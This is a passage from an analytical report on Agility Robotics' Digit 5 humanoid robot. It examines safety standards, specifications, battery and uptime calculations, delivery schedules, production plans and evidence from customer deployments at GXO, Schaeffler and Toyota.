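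The performance levels in ISO 13849 cover faults in the controls, but they don't cover cases where an AI camera system is working and still fails to recognise a person. Agility is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, which deals with the use of AI in safety functions. A buyer can ask Agility now for the AI failure rates it says it wants to measure, without waiting for that document.

Research on the engineering is further along. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concerned physical safety, including using several kinds of sensor to avoid collisions and coping with hardware failures and falls. Fewer dealt with standards, which lagged behind the technology, so engineers have many methods to choose from but no agreed threshold for judging a robot safe.

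NVIDIA may offer its own inspection before ISO finishes. It has opened a Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, whose programme is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, according to Humanoid.guide's *NVIDIA Halos safety platform adds Agility Digit as first adopter*. Accreditation means an outside body has checked the lab's competence. But NVIDIA is Agility's investor and supplier, so a pass from its lab would be stronger evidence than Agility's word and weaker evidence than a pass from a lab with no stake in the result.

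### What the EU will require

Agility plans to expand in Europe, where the law is stricter, from early 2027. ISO and ANSI standards are voluntary, but the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, is binding. Digit 4s could conceivably reach European customers under the old rules, but on Agility's schedule Digit 5 will have to meet the new ones.

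Under the Regulation, a manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, meet a list of essential health and safety requirements, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. On fences, the Regulation requires an autonomous mobile machine to work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, to carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. European law therefore allows Agility's approach in principle. The machine must also be stable enough not to fall over dangerously, which is difficult for a robot with two legs. Its control system must log any safety software uploaded after the sale and keep the log for five years.

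It is less clear how independent the assessment has to be. Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves, so a CE mark often rests only on the manufacturer's word. But the Regulation requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to examine safety systems with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. Digit 5 uses AI to recognise people, and its safety depends on the result. If Agility trains the model and freezes it before shipping, the company could argue that nothing in the robot evolves. A regulator could answer that the behaviour still came from machine learning, and that Agility intends to keep correcting its models after deployment. A European buyer would be wise to ask for the notified body's examination either way.

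A finished standard would make compliance easier to show, because once the European Commission lists a standard under the Regulation, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the requirements it covers. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in March 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard. Until that work is complete, Agility has to show individually that its robot meets each requirement on balance and falls.

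### What other manufacturers claim

In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months, and names Boston Dynamics and 1X alongside Agility. He warns that the standards are far from ready.

Boston Dynamics takes a similar approach to Agility's. It advertises its Atlas humanoid with human detection and "fenceless guarding", meaning that the robot pauses when someone approaches. 1X relies much more on the body of its home robot, NEO, which has a soft covering, weighs about 30 kilograms and moves its joints with tendons. A falling NEO would release about 250 joules by the same rough calculation as for Digit 5, less than a quarter as much. That is an advantage if detection fails, but a robot so light cannot do much of Digit's work, and NEO would be used in homes, where there may be small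 children. The descriptions of Atlas and NEO come from their manufacturers and deserve the same scepticism as Agility's claims.

Koetsier points out that a polished demonstration shows a robot under ideal conditions, whereas its safety depends on how it handles rare and messy ones. The same applies to the launch video in which Digit 5 ducks down. Erikk Cass of iMerit, whom Koetsier interviewed, thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving vehicles in systems for collecting and learning from failures. His company sells data services to developers of such machines, so he has an interest in saying this, but the comparison is fair. Cass also argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong in its decisions. That is too strict for a warehouse, where people will walk up to a robot even when it has made no mistake.

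### What a safety manager should ask for

Before taking down any barriers, a plant's safety manager should ask for each of the following for Digit 5, not an earlier model.

- The certificate and the full test report behind it. They should identify the laboratory, the standard and its edition, and the exact hardware and software versions. The manager should check that the scope includes detecting people, stopping, sitting down and working without barriers, and ask which software updates would require a new test.

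- The rate at which the robot fails to detect people at the required distance, with separate results for people who are crouching, partly hidden or in dim light. Dust and reflections belong in the test too, since both can disrupt a robot's perception in factories, as Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) notes. The number of trials is as important as the rate. Suppose a site has 20 robots and someone approaches each one every five minutes of a 20-hour day. That makes 4,800 approaches a day, so a robot that misses one in 100,000 would miss somebody about every three weeks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than that, Agility would need about 300,000 varied approaches without a miss. At one every 30 seconds, this would take 2,500 robot-hours, which is laborious but feasible.

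- Stopping and sitting times with a full 50-pound load, from top walking speed, on a nearly empty battery and on the most slippery floor at the site. The manager needs the slowest result, because an average would make the separation distance too short for half the stops or thereabouts.

- Every fall, including those in Agility's own laboratory, with the cause, the operating hours and where the robot landed. Bloomberg's report in Claims Journal gives more than 65,000 hours of operation for Agility's robots but no number of falls. Even if there had been none, 65,000 hours would rule out only rates above roughly one fall in 22,000 hours. At that rate, a thousand robots working 20 hours a day would fall more than 300 times a year. And those hours came from robots with different legs.

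- An incident log from every site where Digit 5 has worked. It should include near misses, unnecessary stops, faults in the safety system and each time a supervisor pressed the stop button, even if nobody was hurt. The manager should also be able to call the other customers.

- A risk assessment of the plant itself, covering its blind corners, ramps, loads and busiest shifts, and a named person who will redo it when the layout changes.

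- A trial with the barriers still up. People can walk past outside them while separate cameras record everyone who comes within range, and the manager can then compare that record with what Digit 5 detected.

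## The new legs, battery and hands, and the delivery schedule

Even inside a workcell, Digit 5 would be a stronger machine than Digit 4, with a longer reach and a longer working day. The fullest specifications are in 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. The Digit 4 figures below come from The Robot Report, Demaitre and an Agility Robotics announcement of upgrades in 2025.

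| | Digit 4 | Digit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 5 ft 9 in (1.75 m) | 5 ft 11 in (1.81 m) |
| Weight | About 140 lb (64 kg) | 284 lb (129 kg) |
| Payload | 35 lb (16 kg) | 50 lb (22.7 kg) |
| Highest reach | 5.5 ft (1.68 m) | 7.2 ft (2.2 m) |
| Knees | Bend backward | Bend forward, like a person's |
| Run time per charge | Up to 4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Charging time | About half the run time | 9 minutes |
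| Hands | Grippers for totes | Swappable: paddle, pincher, claw or five fingers |
| Tasks | Mostly moving and stacking totes | Also loading machines, sorting, inspecting, stacking pallets |
| Barriers | Needed | Not needed, if the safety system works as Agility intends |

Sources disagree about Digit 4's battery life. Humanoid.guide lists the robot at 76 kilograms with one hour per charge, while Sacra's *Agility Robotics* gives two to three hours under heavy use. Upgrades since 2023 may explain some of the difference.

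Agility advertises a 40% improvement in payload, but the robot's weight has roughly doubled, so Digit 5 can carry less than a fifth of its own weight, while Digit 4 can carry about a quarter. Agility has not explained what accounts for the extra 144 pounds. Some of the extra weight helps the robot balance, because a heavier body is a better counterweight to the load. A full load held 0.4 metres in front of the robot shifts Digit 4's centre of mass by about 8 centimetres and Digit 5's by about 6.

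For many warehouses, the extra half-metre of reach may be more useful than the extra 15 pounds of lifting capacity, because the robot can get to higher shelves and the upper layers of a pallet. But a load is hardest to control at arm's length overhead, and Agility has not published how much the robot can lift at 2.2 metres.

### Legs for repeated lifting

Digit 4 stands with its legs bent like a bird's, while Digit 5 stands almost upright in the launch video. The straighter stance should make lifting easier on its motors, because a bent leg takes constant effort to hold.

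If the knees support 100 kilograms of robot and a 23-kilogram load, and that weight acts 20 centimetres from the knee joints, each knee needs about 120 newton-metres of torque to stay still. A straighter leg that reduces the distance to 10 centimetres needs only about 60. The heat in an electric motor rises with roughly the square of the torque, so the straighter leg would produce about a quarter as much heat.

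Heat limits repeated lifting because a motor can exceed its steady rating for a second or two to raise one heavy box, but then has to cool down. *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde conçu pour travailler* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Digit 5 can lift its full 50 pounds repeatedly, but Agility has not said how many times an hour. At one lift every 30 seconds, the robot would make 2,400 lifts in a 20-hour day.

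Much of the work in each lift goes into raising the robot's own body. Raising 23 kilograms by a metre takes about 220 joules, while raising 100 kilograms of robot 40 centimetres out of a squat takes about 390. A heavier robot therefore uses more energy each time it bends down to a low shelf and stands back up.

The hips and knees have new motors with cycloidal gearboxes, which Agility designed itself. In a cycloidal gearbox, a disc with a wavy edge rolls inside a ring of pins. Many of the disc's lobes touch the pins at once, so they share a sudden jolt that one or two teeth would take in an ordinary gearbox. That suits a leg, which receives a jolt at every step. *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes*, from the French site Le Fil Robotique, links to a summary of a test in which Agility abruptly removed the floor under the robot. The robot took a corrective step and kept hold of its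 load. The test is useful, but Agility has not said how often the robot succeeds, and the robot needs an empty patch of floor to step onto.

When Digit 5 squats in front of a shelf, its new knees move toward the shelf, so the robot must stand farther back or turn its legs outward. Standing farther back puts the load farther from its body, which strains the hips and arms.

### What the swappable hands allow

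Each of Digit 5's arms ends in an ISO flange, a plate with a standard pattern of bolt holes. Industrial robot arms also use these flanges, so customers can choose from tools already on the market instead of waiting for Agility to design one.

The four kinds of hand suit different objects. A claw can hook under the rim of a tote. A pincher can hold one metal part while the robot places it in a machine. Paddles can hold a cardboard box that has no rim by squeezing its sides. If the friction coefficient between paddle and cardboard is 0.4, holding a 50-pound box takes about 280 newtons on each side, roughly the weight of 28 kilograms. That much force could crush a flimsy box. Five fingers would suit kitting, where a worker gathers the parts for one product into a set.

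A tool that fits the bolts still needs power, control signals and software that can operate it. Its weight may also reduce how much the robot can carry. Makers of industrial arms usually count the tool as part of the payload. If Agility does the same, two 3-kilogram hands would leave about 37 of the 50 pounds for goods.

Digit could do several jobs in a day by swapping its hands. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, according to Diez, engineers have shown Digit removing one set of hands and attaching another in the lab. Agility plans to make the changes autonomous soon. Until then, someone has to be on site to supervise each change, even overnight.

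Agility says Digit 5 can work at every stage of a warehouse's operations, from receiving goods to stacking them for dispatch. The hardware makes this more plausible than it was with Digit 4. But picking one part out of a jumbled bin is much harder than lifting a standard tote, and Agility has not published success rates for the new tasks.

### How many hours a day it can work

Digit 5 runs for a shorter time on a charge than Digit 4 but recharges far faster. Agility gives the ratio of running to charging as 10 to 1, against 2 to 1 for Digit 4. If the robot did nothing except work and charge, its working day would be:

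90 ÷ (90 + 9) ≈ 0.91

0.91 × 24 hours ≈ 21.8 hours

The same calculation gives 16 hours for Digit 4, which matches the figure Demaitre reported. Demaitre also reported about 22 hours "on a charge" for Digit 5, so both reported figures are almost certainly daily totals.

Agility's target is more than 20 hours a day, which leaves up to 1.8 hours for other delays. The robot would charge between 14 and 15 times a day, so it can lose about seven and a half minutes per cycle and still reach 20 hours. Walking to a charger 60 metres away and back, at a metre per second, would take two of those minutes, not counting docking. Hurst named charger placement among the practical constraints that shaped Digit 5, according to Le Fil Robotique.

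The table adds plausible losses one after another. The sizes of the losses are guesses.

| Case, each row adding to the one above | Hours of work a day |
|---|---|
| Working and charging only | 21.8 |
| 4 minutes per cycle for walking to the charger, docking and returning | 20.8 |
| Worn battery: 72 minutes of running, still 9 minutes to charge | 20.1 |
| 5% of the time lost to faults | 19.1 |
| 2 hours a day with nothing to move | 17.5 |

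So 20 hours is feasible for a reliable robot on a busy site, but with little time to spare. Safety stops will also take time if people keep walking up to it.

Digit may lose the most time waiting for work. At Schaeffler's plant in South Carolina, Digit can deliver parts to an industrial washer faster than the washer can clean them, Diez said. Longer battery life would not increase output there. Sankar (2026) makes the same point about seasonal demand in *Agility Robotics*, an investor's analysis of the S-4. A robot capable of working 20 hours a day may end up in a building that runs one shift in February.

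At 14.5 charges a day, Digit 5's battery would go through about 5,300 charging cycles a year, or more than 26,000 over the five-year life Agility assumes for the robot. Ordinary lithium-ion cells lose a noticeable part of their capacity after one to three thousand full cycles, and charging them in nine minutes generally makes this worse. Agility could use a chemistry that tolerates fast charging, such as lithium titanate, which lasts much longer but stores less energy per kilogram. That would be consistent with the short run time and perhaps some of the added weight. Otherwise, the batteries will need replacing, possibly more than once a year. Agility has not published the chemistry or the expected battery life.

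Fast charging still lets a customer run a smaller fleet. Keeping ten robots working at all times would take fifteen Digit 4s, with five charging at any moment, but only eleven Digit 5s, with one charging. The charger has to be powerful because it must restore ninety minutes' worth of energy in nine minutes.

Boston Dynamics chose a different method for Atlas, which runs for four hours, or two with heavy lifting, and then changes its own battery in three minutes (Boston Dynamics, 2025). With heavy lifting, that would allow 23.4 hours of operation a day before other losses. The customer has to buy spare batteries, but each can charge for an hour and a half, which is gentler on the cells than charging in nine minutes.

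### When customers will get one

Agility's dates for Digit 5 have moved several times, and the words around them have changed too.

- March 2025: Contrary Research's *Agility Robotics* gave the end of 2025 as the expected date.
- May 2025: RoboHorizon's *Agility Robotics Plans V5 Platform Expansion to Europe* (2025) said the robot would launch within 18 months, so by November 2026.
- November 2025: Johnson was aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027, as OODA Loop reported.
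- Around the end of 2025: Velagapudi told Wolf Torres that Agility planned to release the robot the following year.
- June 2026: Agility was "now preparing for the commercial launch", according to its merger announcement, which I-Connect007 carried.
- 12 August 2026: Ticong reported that early units would reach customers in December 2026, with wider deployment once Agility had gathered operational and safety data.
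- 4 September 2026: the public S-4 put the launch at the end of 2026.
- 15 September 2026: Agility promised early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year.

Some of these statements are compatible, because "launching" a robot can mean unveiling it, sending a few to friendly customers, or selling it to anyone who asks. The September unveiling arguably met the promise of a 2026 release. Agility could also place a few test units with customers in December and still start its formal early access programme in 2027.

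But the schedule has also slipped. In November 2025, ordinary buyers could expect full availability in early 2027. Ten months later, the date had moved to the end of 2027, a delay of at least nine months. The first customer units have apparently slipped less, from December to some time in the following six months. As of early December 2026, Agility had not announced a delivery.

GXO seems to be planning on the later dates. Its expansion to two more sites begins in early 2027 and uses Digit 4, according to Nexithon Technologies. GXO has more experience with Digit than almost any other customer, so its choice is better evidence about the schedule than a press release.

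The later date is probably good for safety. Early access gives Agility time to learn how Digit 5 behaves around people before hundreds of the robots are in use, and the ISO standard may be closer to publication by then. But anyone who needs a robot in 2027 should plan for the possibility that delivery will be delayed again.

### From about ten robots to 800

Agility had built about ten Digit 5s by autumn 2026, Nexithon Technologies reports. The S-4 projects around 800 in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Sankar describes these figures as an illustrative schedule of robots deployed and operating, so they are totals in the field rather than yearly production.

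Building 800 robots over the whole of 2027 would mean about three every working day. If Agility built most of them in the second half of the year, after learning from early access, the rate would be closer to six. Neither rate is extraordinary for a factory, but it would be difficult to get there from ten with new legs, new batteries and a safety system that nobody has yet used at a customer's site.

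The release dates make the projection harder to believe. General availability is not due until the end of 2027, so nearly all of the 800 robots would have to go to early access customers. The single 1,000-robot order is large enough to cover them, but hundreds of robots for one customer is more than "early access" usually means. The S-4 projection was also based on a launch at the end of 2026, so 800 now looks more like an upper limit for 2027 than a central estimate.

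Agility often points to the capacity of RoboFab, its factory in Salem. Agility Robotics (2023) announced that the 70,000-square-foot building could make hundreds of robots in its first year and eventually more than 10,000 a year, with over 500 workers. In July 2024 Goldman reported a forecast of hundreds of Digits, followed by thousands the next year. Deployment has been far smaller, and by October 2026 each of Agility's customers still had fewer than ten robots, based on the counts in Nexithon Technologies' article.

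Design capacity is what a factory could make if it had all its equipment, enough trained workers, every part on time and a buyer for every robot. RoboFab has lacked at least the buyers. Making 10,000 robots a year would mean finishing 40 every working day, or one every 12 minutes of an eight-hour shift. At that rate, 500 workers could spend a combined total of about 100 hours on each robot, including testing and repairs. Early units of a complicated machine usually take much longer.

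Parts can be a worse constraint than labour, because one missing part stops a robot from leaving the factory. If a robot has 1,000 separately ordered parts and each has a 99.9% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. Factories hold stock to avoid this, but stock costs money and becomes scrap when the design changes. Agility designs its own cycloidal gearboxes, so it can't order more from a catalogue if supply falls short.

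Sacra describes RoboFab as a factory that grows by copying standard production cells, so Agility can add capacity in steps. Agility projects only about $8 million of capital spending from 2026 to 2028, according to Sankar. That excludes the cost of the robots, and some of the equipment it needs may already be in place. Even so, it is a small budget for going from about ten Digit 5s to thousands, unless suppliers make much of the investment.

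RoboFab is probably big enough to meet Agility's needs for years. Agility projects a fleet of 25,000 robots for 2035. If each robot lasts five years, that fleet needs average production of about 5,000 a year, half of the 10,000 the factory is designed to build. That capacity is therefore a poor guide to how many robots RoboFab will produce in 2027.

Foxconn could help with the parts of production that Agility has never done at scale. It assembles electronics in very large numbers, buys components cheaply, and knows how to design automated tests that catch bad circuit boards before they go into finished products. Nexithon Technologies sees Foxconn's investment as a bet on manufacturing. The simplest arrangement would be for Foxconn to supply circuit boards, cables or battery packs while Agility makes the legs and assembles the robots in Salem. Foxconn could also build whole robots if demand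 exceeded RoboFab's capacity.

An investment does not commit Foxconn to any of this. Agility also has reasons to keep final assembly close. In testimony that the Senate Commerce Committee published in March 2026, Shelton said that Agility assembled all its robots in the United States, in a factory beside its research teams. Being so close helps while the design is still changing, because an engineer can walk over to see why a knee doesn't fit. Foxconn's strengths will matter more once Agility has a design that can go a year without changes.

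## What earlier Digit robots have done at customers' sites

Digits have worked for paying customers since 2024, but there are not many of them, and most do similar work, carrying a container a short distance between two machines.

| Site | Task | Start | Robots | Agreement | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GXO, Flowery Branch, Georgia | Moving totes from wheeled robots to a conveyor | Pilot in late 2023, rental agreement in June 2024 | 3 (Agility, October 2026) | Multi-year RaaS | GXO and Agility |
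| Schaeffler, Cheraw, South Carolina | Carrying baskets of metal parts, loading and unloading a parts washer | Early 2025 | 3 across its US plants (Schaeffler, December 2025 and July 2026); 8 (Agility's slides, by July 2026) | Purchase, alongside a minority stake in Agility | Schaeffler, Agility and reporters |
| Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada, Woodstock, Ontario | Loading and unloading totes of car parts | Year-long pilot, then commercial work planned from April 2026 | 3 at first, 7 under contract | RaaS | Toyota and Agility |
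| Mercado Libre, San Antonio, Texas | Warehouse work, details unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Commercial agreement | Both companies for the agreement, only Agility for robots at work |
| Amazon | Moving empty totes | Test announced in October 2023 | Unpublished | Test | Amazon, for the test |

### Moving a tote at GXO

GXO piloted Digit in 2023 at its Flowery Branch warehouse, which handles clothing for Spanx. TTNews' *GXO Logistics Testing Humanoid Robot at Georgia Facility* called the robot "a little slow" during the pilot. GXO still signed an agreement to rent Digit the next year, and Agility Robotics (2024) described this as the industry's first formal commercial deployment of humanoid robots.

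The main job goes roughly like this:

1. Before Digit starts, Agility's engineers map the area and set up a workflow in Arc, the company's fleet software. The workflow specifies where to pick up, where to put down and what kind of container to expect.
2. A wheeled robot brings a tote to Digit.
3. Arc coordinates the handover, so that Digit starts lifting only when there is a tote to lift.
4. Digit locates the tote with its sensors, grips it and lifts it while keeping its balance.
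5. Digit carries the tote to the conveyor and sets it down. The wheeled robot is then free to fetch another.

Digit has also stacked totes and loaded them onto wheeled robots, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). Staff also use Arc for daily management and troubleshooting, MoveTheNeedle.news reports.

People presumably step in when something interrupts this routine, for example if a tote arrives crooked, the conveyor is full, or Digit drops its load. They have to stop the robot before entering the workcell to fix the problem. GXO and Agility have not published how often this happens.

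The best available indication of how often Digit needs help is Agility's claim of about 98% accuracy "while on-task" at GXO, which Nexithon Technologies reports. Agility may mean that Digit moves 98 of every 100 totes without a mistake. If so, and if each mistake requires a person, a robot that moves one tote a minute would need help about every 50 minutes. That would be tolerable with three robots and one attendant nearby, but a nuisance with 50 robots. "While on-task" also seems to exclude time when Digit is charging, waiting or broken.

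### Three robots or eight at Schaeffler

Digit has loaded and unloaded a parts-washing machine at Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw since the beginning of 2025, according to Carstens in Schaeffler's article *Welcome aboard Robo*. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes Digit carrying 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt. These tasks are probably two steps in the same process.

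Each trip takes about a minute, and the robot works two four-hour shifts with a break to recharge. If the walk back takes another minute, Digit can carry 240 baskets a day, or 6,000 pounds of metal (2.7 tonnes). This account is more informative than anything public about Digit's work at GXO because it includes the load, pace and working hours, although it omits stoppages.

Schaeffler's description of the arrangement is ambiguous. Carstens calls it a pilot project, but also suggests that Digit may be one of the first humanoids to work permanently and commercially in a factory. The arrangement stems from a November 2024 deal in which Schaeffler took a minority stake in Agility and agreed to buy Digits for its plants. *Schaeffler plans global use of Agility Robotics' Digit humanoid* (Crowe, 2024) notes that the companies did not disclose how many.

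Schaeffler said in December 2025, and again in July 2026, that three Digits worked in its US plants, but Agility's slides list eight, according to Nexithon Technologies. Robots that arrived after Schaeffler's July statement cannot explain the difference, because Paradi Lab (2026), an investor's post of 5 July, already cited eight "deployments" at Schaeffler from Agility's presentation.

One possible explanation is that Agility counts robots under contract, including some that have not started work. The two counts differ in this way at Toyota, with seven robots contracted and three in the first group. Paradi Lab also describes the three robots at GXO as "booked", so that figure might include robots that were not yet working. For Schaeffler, the customer's count is better because the company can see what is in its plants and, as an Agility shareholder, has little reason to understate the number.

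According to the same post, about 100 Digits are at customers' sites. That is very hard to reconcile with the counts for individual customers. Even the higher figures for GXO, Schaeffler and Toyota add up to only 18, so Amazon and Mercado Libre would have to have more than 80 between them.

Schaeffler plans to use hundreds of humanoids in the United States and Europe by 2030, but many of them may not be Digits. In May 2026 the London company Humanoid (2026) announced a binding agreement to supply Schaeffler with a four-digit number of robots. They move on wheels, and the first should start work in Germany before the end of 2026. According to Schaeffler's *Production reimagined*, the company also plans to use humanoids from Hexagon Robotics in its plants.

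Schaeffler also makes money from humanoids by selling the motors and gears that move their joints. The company Humanoid will buy these parts from Schaeffler under the same agreement. Using robots in its own plants therefore helps Schaeffler advertise its components, whether or not Digit saves it money.

### Toyota, Mercado Libre and Amazon

Toyota is probably the most persuasive example among the newer customers. It tested three Digits for about a year at its Woodstock plant before signing a rental agreement in February 2026. Global News' *Meet Digit* (2026) reports that the agreement covers seven robots, starting with three. Tim Hollander, president of Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada, said the company chose Digit "after evaluating a number of robots".

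The robots' job is to move totes of parts on and off automated tuggers, small vehicles that tow carts around the plant. This connects the plant's automated deliveries to the RAV4 assembly line, according to Rubber World's *Toyota to use humanoid robots at Ontario plant*. Work was due to start in early April. The robots need to be reliable because a missing tote can hold up the line. If Toyota puts the other four robots to work, that will be good evidence that the first three were reliable.

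Mercado Libre, a Latin American e-commerce company, has agreed to use Digit at its warehouse in San Antonio and to explore uses in Latin America. It is unclear how far this has gone. In July 2026, Agility Robotics' *Agility Opens New Fremont Facility to Accelerate Physical AI Development* listed Mercado Libre among four customers with "active humanoid deployments". In its own announcement, Mercado Libre said it was excited about testing the robot, according to Nexithon Technologies. Mercado Libre has not published the number of robots or any results.

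Agility's list of active deployments leaves out Amazon, one of the best-known names associated with Digit. Amazon announced in October 2023 that it would test Digit on moving empty totes. Carstens later wrote that Amazon rented the robots, and Global News named it among the companies deploying them, but neither says where or how many robots were used. The test may have ended, or it may continue on a scale that neither Amazon nor Agility considers a deployment. Three years have passed without an announcement of a larger order, although Amazon runs so many warehouses that even a modest success could have led to one.

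GXO and Schaeffler have confirmed that they have robots at work, and Toyota has confirmed a pilot and a contract. There is less evidence for Mercado Libre and Amazon. Nexithon Technologies describes GXO's deployment as the only one a customer has confirmed, which seems too strict, since the same article reports Schaeffler's statements about its three Digits.

### What 100,000 totes and 65,000 hours amount to

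Agility's most quoted result is that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at Flowery Branch. Agility announced this in November 2025 in *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment*. GXO repeated the figure in October 2026, and neither company published a higher one in between.

If the count began with the rental agreement on 27 June 2024, the robots took about 515 days to move 100,000 totes, an average of about 190 a day for the whole site. A person who put one tote on the conveyor every 20 seconds would move that many in about an hour.

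The rate per robot depends on how many robots there were and how long they worked, which GXO and Agility have not published. These are some possibilities:

| Robots and hours | Totes per robot-hour, working every day | Totes per robot-hour, weekdays only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 8 hours a day | 24 | 34 |
| 3 robots, 8 hours a day | 8 | 11 |
| 3 robots, 16 hours a day | 4 | 6 |

At Cheraw's pace of a minute each way, a robot would move 30 containers an hour, so only the first row comes close. The GXO robots probably spent much of the period waiting, switched off or working alone while Agility improved the system. Digit also can't move totes that the wheeled robots haven't brought, so the low average doesn't prove that Digit is slow. But the verified numbers are compatible with very light duty, which casts doubt on the rating of Flowery Branch in New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment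 Tracker* (2026) as the only verified "high-duty" Digit site.

The other common figure is 65,000 operating hours. Digit 4 can work 16 hours a day, so:

65,000 ÷ 16 ÷ 365 ≈ 11 robot-years

At one eight-hour shift a day, five days a week, 65,000 hours would be about 31 robot-years. That experience is useful to a company that is still finding out what breaks, but the 1,000 robots in Agility's large order, working 20 hours a day, would pass 65,000 hours on their fourth day.

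Most of those hours cannot have gone into moving the 100,000 totes. At one tote a minute, that work takes about 1,700 hours, less than 3% of the total. Even at five minutes a tote, it takes about 8,300 hours, or 13%. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) points out that the total covers Agility's commercial work and customer programmes together, not just its work with GXO. The total may also include time when robots were switched on and waiting, because Agility has not defined an operating hour.

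Reports also differ on how many sites produced the hours. Crowe wrote in September 2026 that Digit had worked at nine customer sites. In June, The Robot Report described commitments across nine facilities, and Nexithon Technologies also calls the nine "committed". A customer can commit a facility long before a robot arrives, so fewer than nine sites may have working Digits. Agility hopes to have up to 25 committed facilities by the end of 2027.

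Nexithon Technologies lists measures that nobody has published, and three of them would settle most of these questions.

- Totes per robot-hour would show how fast Digit works, and therefore how many robots a site needs. The count should include time spent waiting and recovering from mistakes.
- Uptime is the share of scheduled hours in which the robot is fit to work. A Digit that moves 40 totes an hour but is out of order for half of each shift is no better than a steady one that moves 20.
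- Human interventions per hour would show how many robots one attendant can look after. The cause and length of each intervention matter too, since straightening a tote takes seconds and replacing a motor may take a day.

Sauvage of TDK Ventures, which first invested in Agility in 2020, told ION Analytics that the measures to watch include uptime, utilisation and customers' return on investment. He also named growth at existing customers and expansion from one workflow to several. There is more public evidence on these two than on the first three.

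### Whether customers want more

GXO's decision to use Digit at two more sites is the best evidence in the robot's favour. GXO announced on 26 October 2026 that the robots would help to fulfil online orders at warehouses in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee. It plans to replace the Digit 4s with Digit 5s at some point after the new model goes on sale. Koetsier (2026) argues in *Agility's First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More* that GXO would not have expanded if the robots in Georgia had performed badly.

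That inference is reasonable because GXO has watched Digit for three years and has performance data that outsiders lack. Setting up Digit in two more buildings will also test whether Agility can repeat the installation, which is harder to fake than a good result at one closely managed site. Still, the commitment may be small. EconoTimes reports that the companies have not disclosed how many robots will go to the new sites, what GXO will pay or how much it expects to save. In 2024, GXO reported having more than 970 facilities, so three sites would be about 0.3% of them.

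Patrick Kelleher, GXO's chief executive, says the robots create "measurable value". According to Nexithon Technologies, he also told Forbes that GXO has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. A robot can do useful work and still cost more than the work is worth. If Kelleher is right about the timing, GXO will have waited about five years from its first pilot for a return. A large logistics company can afford that as research, but a smaller warehouse that needs to cut its costs this year probably can't.

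GXO is also working with Agility's rivals. On 12 November, 17 days after the Digit announcement, it announced a letter of intent for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years from Apptronik, another American company (Koetsier, 2026, *GXO Doubles Down On Humanoids*). GXO and Apptronik have already tried the robots on more than 50 logistics tasks at Apptronik's test site, and the first deployment in North America should follow in late 2027. GXO also rents robots from a third maker, Reflex Robotics.

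GXO's letter of intent for Apollo is not an order. It is subject to successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), and GXO may end up with very few Apollos. Trying several makers is also sensible when a technology is immature. But GXO knows Digit better than any other customer does, and its largest public number is for another robot. Digit has more experience at GXO than its rivals but no exclusive claim on the business, and GXO can use competition among three suppliers to push for lower prices.

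Agility has other prospects. AGCO, which makes farm machinery, has agreed to a pilot that should begin in 2027, and three unnamed manufacturers are in paid programmes to develop uses for the robot, MoveTheNeedle.news reports. Paid programmes are more meaningful than free demonstrations, although a company may pay for a trial and then decide against the robot. A December 2026 project with the US Air Force involves inspection rather than carrying totes, and is too new to have produced many results.

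Five customers already have agreements or tests with Agility. None has publicly reported a profit from Digit or put dozens of the robots to work in one building, and revenue from these sites is still small.

### What happened to the workers

The best-documented case is at Cheraw, where, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, the person who used to carry the baskets became a supervisor after Digit took over the job. This was a good outcome for that worker, but it does not show what would happen with hundreds of robots, because a plant needs far fewer supervisors than people who carry things and could not promote everyone.

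The robot also created some work. Futurism's *Call The Sitter* describes an Agility contractor who watched Digit at Cheraw from outside its plexiglass enclosure. If one contractor has to watch one robot carry baskets for a whole shift, the robot saves no labour. That is normal in an early trial, and the saving comes later if one person can look after ten robots.

Carstens, writing for Schaeffler, presents humanoids as an answer to a labour shortage and does not expect them to replace people. Toyota and Agility said Digit would take over repetitive, tiring tasks and free employees for more valuable ones. The physical benefit is easy to believe, since few people would choose to carry 240 metal baskets a day. But Toyota has not published any evidence on where the employees went, which is needed to judge whether they got better jobs. GXO says its robots improve working conditions, but it has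 not disclosed their effect on employment either.

With perhaps a dozen or two Digits at work, any effect on overall employment would be too small to measure. Layoffs may also be a poor measure, because warehouse workers quit often and an employer can reduce its staff by not replacing them. To find out whether Digit eliminates jobs, researchers would have to compare a site's entry-level hiring before and after the robots arrive, adjusting for changes in how much the site ships.

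## What the $300 million order consists of

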